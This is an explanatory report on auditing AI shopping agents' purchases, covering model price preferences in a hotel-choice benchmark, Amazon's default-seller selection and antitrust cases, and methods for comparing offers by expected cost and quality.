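Choosing between hotels is harder, because the cheaper room is usually worse in some way. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices among 179 real New York hotels. Each choice had two or three options and appeared in two orders, to separate a preference for a hotel from a tendency to pick the first option listed.

In one choice, a three-star hotel with a review score of 8.0 cost $148 and a four-star hotel with a score of 8.2 cost $281. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the three-star hotel, while Phi-4 Mini and DeepSeek-R1 7B chose the four-star one. Across all the two-hotel choices, GPT-5.4 spent an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini spent $393. The user in the test had stated no preference about price for either model to violate.

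Five small models picked the first hotel listed 88% to 100% of the time, so a booking site could decide what they bought by reordering its list.

Kireyev also estimated how much each model would pay for one extra point of review score on a $250 room: $107 for GPT-5.4, $222 for GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano. An operator that switched to a smaller model to save money on computing could therefore send its users to more expensive hotels. Studies of human travelers put the value of a point at no more than about $61, below the lowest estimate for any model tested. But those studies measured somewhat different things, and nobody has given people the same choices. The models' dollar figures also depend on how the researcher asks. When Phi-4 Mini had to explain its reasoning first, its estimate fell from $1,020 to $147. The ranking of models by how much they would pay was more stable.

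### Newer versions of the tested models

Companies have since released successors to most of these models. Anthropic now offers Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in place of the versions tested here. OpenAI has moved from GPT-4.1 and the GPT-5 series to GPT-6.2, and Google from Gemini 2.5 and 3 to Gemini 4. The results above don't show how the new models behave.

Progress in AI has clearly reduced simple mistakes, such as missing the cheapest of eight identical listings, but it is a poor guide to what a model prefers. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the finished version, the model switched from favoring the bottom row in ACES to favoring the top, and its most frequent choice of office lamp changed. Kireyev found that more capable models chose more consistently but were no more likely to favor low prices. An operator would have to repeat these tests with each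 new model.

### Which of these choices a price check would catch

Checking only the purchased product's price catches very few of these choices. Comparing the purchase with every offer that met the user's request catches more, but also raises false alarms.

| What the agent did | Check on the same product | Check against every suitable offer |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cheaper identical listing | Catches it | Catches it |
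| Bought a $601 ticket for a user who wanted the cheapest | Misses it | Catches it |
| Bought a sponsored flight for $750 more than a similar one | Misses it | Catches it |
| Bought a better seat for a wealthy user who stated no preference | Finds no gap | Finds a gap, which may be a false alarm |
| Chose a $281 hotel over a $148 one | Finds no gap | Finds a gap, which may be a false alarm |
| Chose a poorer user's insurance only for its low premium | Finds no gap | Finds no gap, which may be a miss |
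| Took the first option, which happened to be the cheapest | Finds no gap | Finds no gap |

In the last row the user lost nothing, so both checks are right about that purchase. But neither detects the agent's habit of taking the first option, which will cost the user money as soon as a shop lists something expensive first.

Checking a single purchase can't show why the agent made its choice. A user who suspects that an agent is spending more because they seem rich could run the same request simultaneously in a second session without access to their profile or inbox. If the agent recommends the $601 ticket with the data and the $91 ticket without it several times in a row, the data is the likely cause. This test wouldn't reveal a sponsorship, because the operator's instructions would be the same in both sessions. To check for one, the user would have to give the same request to another company's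 agent, preferably one with different sponsors.

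## Amazon's default seller and the differences a price hides

After finding the right product, an agent may still have to choose a seller. On Amazon, several sellers can offer the same product on one page, and Amazon picks one as the default. An agent that accepts the default can pay exactly the price a tracker recorded and still get its user a worse deal than another seller on the page offered.

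### How Amazon picks the default

Amazon requires sellers to list their offers on the existing page for a product, so a shoe in one size and color has one page however many sellers stock it. Amazon is often one of those sellers. Other sellers can ship orders themselves or pay for Fulfillment by Amazon, in which Amazon stores, packs and delivers their goods. The Buy Now and Add to Cart buttons select one seller's offer, called the Featured Offer. Buyers who want another seller have to open a separate list, which Amazon sorts by price plus delivery. By a common industry estimate, about 80% of Amazon's sales go through the two buttons.

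Amazon publishes its criteria for choosing the default seller but not how it weights them. *Become the Featured Offer* lists price, availability, delivery speed and customer service. Amazon judges service partly by how often a seller's orders are defective, cancelled or late. The seller must also be able to ship the item to the buyer's address, so the default can depend on where the buyer lives.

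Amazon used to exclude sellers with poor records before it ranked the remaining offers. Amazon said in *Updates to Featured Offer eligibility requirements* that it would remove this step between July and the end of 2026 because the step no longer helped customers. Performance still counts in the ranking, but a seller that Amazon would once have excluded could now become the default, for example when nobody else has stock.

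Outsiders can't find out why a particular offer won. A seller posting as Seller_cUyueEExXtINN asked on Amazon's forum why the company had featured an offer that cost 40% more and took longer to arrive. An Amazon moderator replied that the criteria were internal and that the company couldn't share its reasons.

### How often a cheaper offer loses

*Steering in One Click* (Raval, 2022) used Keepa's records of about 834,000 products in the United States, Britain, Germany and France. When a product had several offers, the default offer cost more than the cheapest one 15% to 27% of the time in most categories, and 30% to 45% of the time for books, music, films and video games. The median difference was only 1% to 4% in almost every category. For one video game, Amazon was the default seller at $25.10. Another seller offered it for $24.99 with the same delivery date, and a third for $24.97 with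 delivery about a week later.

Raval also estimated that, against Amazon's own offer, even a hypothetical seller with a million ratings and a perfect score ranked as if its price were 16% higher when Amazon delivered its goods and 46% higher when it shipped them itself. To replace a $60 offer from Amazon as the default, the seller would have to charge less than about $52 with Amazon delivery, or less than about $41 if it shipped the goods itself.

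Part of this handicap comes from pages where Amazon left the main button empty because only outside sellers had the product. Without those pages, the figures fall to 10% and 31%. The 31% may also reflect slower delivery, which Keepa didn't record, but the 10% can't, because Amazon delivers both offers in that comparison equally fast.

Raval estimated that, if sellers kept their prices the same, removing both handicaps would lower the default price by only 0.6% on average, and by 2.1% on products where Amazon had been the default. In a 2024 summary of *Steering in One Click*, Raval describes the effects on the default price as large, so later estimates may be higher.

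*Investigating Nudges toward Related Sellers on E-commerce Marketplaces* (Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) recorded more than 75,000 cases in four countries in which sellers competed to be the default seller. In the United States, Amazon won 86% of the contests it entered, and in about a quarter of those wins its offer wasn't the cheapest.

Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues concede in *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (2024) that often being the default seller doesn't prove favoritism, because customers may prefer Amazon. The researchers therefore showed 200 people the competing offers for 60 products. The participants chose Amazon or its affiliated sellers 31% of the time, while Amazon's algorithm had chosen those sellers for the same products more than 80% of the time. The survey was somewhat tilted against Amazon, since the researchers had picked only products with a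 cheaper offer, and Amazon has no seller rating to show. The participants also weren't spending their own money.

### Amazon's defense

Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, told Congress that the default probably does favor products that can ship with Prime. Raval quotes him as saying Amazon was "trying to pick the offer that we predict the customer would most like". This is a reasonable defense of preferring fast delivery. In the survey by Dash and colleagues, 66% of American participants said they choose offers that Amazon delivers, compared with less than 40% in Germany and France.

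*Entry Into Two-Sided Markets Shaped By Platform-Guided Search* (Lee and Musolff, 2023) provides the best evidence for Amazon, using actual sales records for 50,486 products. It found a smaller tilt toward Amazon, equivalent to a 6% discount. Buyers liked Amazon's offers enough that the tilt left them slightly better off, by about $9 per product per month in total. Low prices also strongly improved a seller's chance of being the default, which made sellers compete harder. But the estimated benefit assumes that Amazon doesn't use the tilt to charge more, and a price increase of just over 2% could turn it into a loss.

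Amazon may also treat its own offers differently in different parts of the site. *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* (Jürgensmeier and Skiera, 2023) found almost no evidence that Amazon favored its own offers in search results on three national sites.

A default seller that suits most buyers can be the wrong choice for a user who told the agent to find the lowest price and didn't mind waiting a week.

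### The Italian and European cases

Regulators have focused mainly on the harm to rival sellers and delivery companies. In December 2021 Italy fined Amazon €1.128 billion. According to the Italian Competition Authority's *Amazon fined over € 1,128 billion for abusing its dominant position* (2021), Amazon gave outside sellers the Prime label only if they used its delivery service, and the label improved their chances of becoming the Featured Offer. This put sellers that delivered just as well through another company at a disadvantage. The authority ordered Amazon to offer the same benefits to any seller that met fair, published delivery standards.

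A court in Rome upheld the main findings in September 2025 but found that the authority hadn't properly explained a 50% increase in the fine, according to Reuters' *Italian court cuts 1.1-billion-euro antitrust fine on Amazon* (2025). The authority then reduced the fine to €752.4 million (heise online, *Italy*). Amazon appealed against the reduced fine in February 2026 (Boyce, *Amazon files appeal against reduced €752 million Italian antitrust fine*). Both sides have also challenged the court's ruling before Italy's Council of State, according to TecnoAndroid's *Amazon vs Antitrust la battaglia arriva al Consiglio di Stato*.

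The European Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion about France, Germany and Spain (*Commission accepts commitments by Amazon barring it from using marketplace seller data*, 2022). It settled the case in December 2022 by making Amazon's promises legally binding. Amazon agreed to choose the default seller without bias and to show a second competing offer where relevant (BEUC, *Commission antitrust decision obliges Amazon to give consumers more choice*, 2022). It also agreed to let Prime sellers choose their own delivery companies (*Commission accepts commitments by Amazon*). The deadline was June 2023 (Transport Topics, *Amazon Agrees to EU Antitrust Truce in Marketplace Data Probe*). Raval, Dash and colleagues, and Lee and Musolff all used older data, so the default may work differently in Europe now.

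The second offer gives a European user another price to compare, although Amazon still chooses which offer to show. The EU has since gone further with its Digital Markets Act, which bans the largest platforms from ranking their own products above other companies' similar products. A platform can't defend itself by arguing that customers benefit overall.

Such rules can have drawbacks. Britain's regulation of Amazon's algorithm increased price competition, mainly in niche markets with lower-rated products, but reduced variety, purchases and average product ratings, according to MSI's *Does Regulating Platform Recommendation Algorithms Help Sellers and Buyers?*. This gives some support to Amazon's argument that buyers care about more than price.

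### Why the default passes a price check

Suppose Amazon is the default seller of a coffee grinder at $120. Another seller on the same page charges $110, with the same delivery from Amazon's warehouse and the same right of return. The agent presses Buy Now and pays $120. The user then looks up the tracker's Featured Offer series, which also shows $120. In the formula for a price check,

price gap = $10 + ($110 − $120) = $0

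The Featured Offer series follows whichever seller Amazon selects. If Amazon steers buyers to a more expensive seller, the benchmark rises as much as the price the agent pays. The series can still show whether Amazon's default price changed overnight, but it can't show that a different seller would have been better.

The tracker's series for the lowest new price would show the $110 offer. It would also show cheaper offers from slow or unreliable sellers, so a user who relied on it would sometimes blame an agent for avoiding a bad seller. Raval could partly separate good offers from bad ones by using Keepa's full list of offers, including who delivered each one and how buyers had rated the seller.

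Amazon's default seller saves time for people who don't want to compare sellers. Lee and Musolff cite Amazon's figure that 28% of purchases on the site take three minutes or less. An agent could read the whole list of sellers in seconds, so it has less reason to rely on the default.

### Two $60 offers

The cheapest seller isn't always the best choice either. To compare sellers, an agent can add the average cost of things going wrong to the price:

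expected cost = price + (chance of a bad order × cost of fixing it) + (chance of a later breakdown × cost to the user)

Suppose two sellers offer the same desk fan for $60, including shipping. Seller A sends a bad order, such as a broken fan or the wrong model, 2% of the time. It provides a prepaid return label, so the user loses only half an hour, worth $10 at $20 an hour. Seller B sends a bad order 7% of the time. It is based abroad, and returning a fan takes an hour and costs $30 in postage, for a total of $50.

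The fan also has a 5% chance of breaking later in its first year. The manufacturer will replace a fan bought from A, which will take the user another half hour. It won't honor the warranty on one bought from B, so the user has to buy a new fan for $60.

| | Seller A | Seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Price with shipping | $60.00 | $60.00 |
| Bad orders | 2% × $10 = $0.20 | 7% × $50 = $3.50 |
| Later breakdowns | 5% × $10 = $0.50 | 5% × $60 = $3.00 |
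| Expected cost | $60.70 | $66.50 |

A is $5.80 cheaper on average, although a price check would find no difference. If B cut its price to $57, A would still be $2.80 cheaper. Even if B's fans also came with A's warranty, B's expected cost at that price would be $61.00, 30 cents more than A's, because the five extra percentage points of failure risk and the expensive returns would outweigh the $3 discount.

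The result depends heavily on the cost of a return. If B also provided a prepaid label and the same warranty, its $57 offer would have an expected cost of $58.20, and the agent should choose it despite the higher failure rate. But if the user needed the fan by a certain day and a bad order from either seller would cost $100, three extra points of failure risk would cancel a $3 saving.

A user who finds B's $57 offer after the agent has paid A $60 may wrongly conclude that the agent wasted $3. Asking B's customers might not correct this mistake, because 93 out of 100 of their orders would have arrived without a problem.

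### What seller ratings leave out

The agent in this example knew each seller's failure rate. On Amazon, it would have to estimate the rate from the seller's average rating, share of positive ratings and number of ratings.

Those figures can be misleading. If Amazon handled the delivery itself, it may strike out a low rating about delivery, which then no longer counts against the seller. This is fair to a seller that did nothing wrong, but it deprives buyers of useful information about whether a parcel will arrive on time. Sellers that ship their own goods can't have ratings struck out this way.

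Dash and colleagues found that Amazon had struck out 82% of the low ratings for American sellers using its fulfillment service. Counting those ratings lowered the typical seller's share of positive feedback by 11 percentage points, putting it below that of sellers who shipped their own orders. Amazon had also struck out a complaint about receiving a used product, which isn't obviously a delivery problem. An agent that trusted the displayed ratings could therefore underestimate the chance of a bad order from sellers that use Amazon's fulfillment service.

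### Wrong sizes, unwanted terms and counterfeits

An agent can get a good price on the wrong product, and a price check may not reveal the mistake. Suppose an agent orders size 8 shoes for a user who wears size 9. If the user looks up the product code from the order, they will find the price of the same size 8 shoes. That price may match what the agent paid exactly, even though the user can't wear the shoes. The same can happen with a charger that has the wrong connector or a grinder made for another country's voltage.

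Terms can matter as much as the product. In the earlier hotel example, an agent that booked the $170 non-refundable room instead of the $200 flexible one would appear to have saved $30. But a user with a 40% chance of cancelling would pay only 0.60 × $200 = $120 on average for the flexible room, so the agent's choice would cost that user an average of $50 more.

Shops can steer buyers toward certain purchase terms by preselecting an option. Italy fined two Amazon companies €10 million for preselecting "recurring purchase" instead of a single order on many products, according to the Italian Competition Authority's *a sanction of EUR 10 million to Amazon for unfair commercial practice*. Suppose a pack of water filters costs $20, or $19 as a recurring purchase. An agent that leaves the recurring option selected saves $1 on the first pack. If the user doesn't notice in time, they pay another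 $19 for a second pack they didn't want, which a check of the first order would miss.

Counterfeits can make the wrong purchase look better in a price check. If a fake version of a $60 fan sells for $40, the agent that buys it seems to have found a bargain, and the agent that buys the real one seems to have wasted $20. Honest sellers face the same comparison. In a reply to Amazon's announcement about the Featured Offer, one seller complained that they had dropped products because they couldn't match the price of knock-offs or stolen goods on other sites.

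Grey-market goods are harder to judge because they are genuine products sold outside the manufacturer's authorized channels, often in a different country. The main difference may be that the manufacturer won't honor the warranty locally. The lower price is a real saving unless the product breaks and the buyer has to replace it.

Delivery by Amazon doesn't guarantee that a product is safe. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission found the company liable for hazardous goods sent through its fulfillment service. Morningstar's *Judge Dismisses Amazon Challenge to Consumer Product Safety Commission Orders* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 a federal judge rejected Amazon's challenge to the agency's orders, which involve more than 400,000 products.

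### Correcting a price for quality

When two products differ in known ways, a checker can use hedonic adjustment. This method estimates each feature's value from the prices of many products, then corrects the benchmark price for the features that differ. Statistical agencies use it so that a price increase caused by improvements to a computer doesn't count as inflation.

Suppose data on 200 coffee grinders produce this formula:

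estimated price = $60 + $30 for steel burrs + $15 for each year of warranty

The agent paid $120 for a grinder with steel burrs, the parts that crush the beans, and a two-year warranty. The user later finds one for $105 that also has steel burrs but has a one-year warranty. The extra year is worth $15, so the adjusted benchmark is $105 + $15 = $120 and the gap disappears. If both grinders had two-year warranties, no adjustment would be needed and the $15 gap would remain.

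The formula can attribute value to a feature that comes from something else. Grinders with longer warranties may also have better motors. If the data don't include motor quality, part of the $15 is the value of the motor, and the formula will overvalue a grinder with a long warranty and a poor motor. Raval's 46% handicap has a similar problem. Without data on delivery speed, it combines the effect of slow delivery with any favoritism toward Amazon.

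A market price also reflects little of what one person needs. The second year of warranty is worth nothing to a user who will move abroad in six months and can't use it there. For someone with weak hands, a jar that is easy to open might matter more than the formula. An agent can allow for such needs only if it has information about them.

Rare faults are the hardest to include. Suppose one grinder in 200 eventually overheats. Even among 100 reviewers who have owned it long enough for the fault to appear, the chance that none of them has experienced it is

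0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 61%

A new model has no long-term owners, so neither its reviews nor its price can reflect the fault. An agent that bought it may have made a sensible choice that turned out badly. The same hindsight problem arises when an airfare falls after a booking.

### What to record at purchase

To judge quality and terms later, a user needs more than the prices of the rejected offers.

| What the agent should save | What it helps the user judge |
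|---|---|
| The original request, including size, intended use and deadline | Whether the product was suitable |
| Every offer on the page, with seller, total cost and delivery date | Whether the default was worth its price |
| The exact model, its condition and the country it was made for | Whether the product was new, genuine and compatible |
| The return address and who pays the postage | How much a bad order would cost |
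| Who honors the warranty, where and for how long | How much a later breakdown would cost |
| Cancellation and renewal terms, and any preselected options | Whether the agent accepted unwanted terms |
| The failure rate the agent assumed and its source | Whether the agent had a good reason to choose that seller |

When a product arrives, the agent should also save its serial number, if it has one. The manufacturer can often use the number to confirm that the product is genuine and under warranty.

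One purchase can't show whether the assumed failure rate was right. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 2% and a 7% failure rate, an operator would need about 270 orders from each seller. Few users will place that many orders with one seller, but an operator could pool many users' orders and match them to records of returns and repairs, including those for faults that appeared months later.
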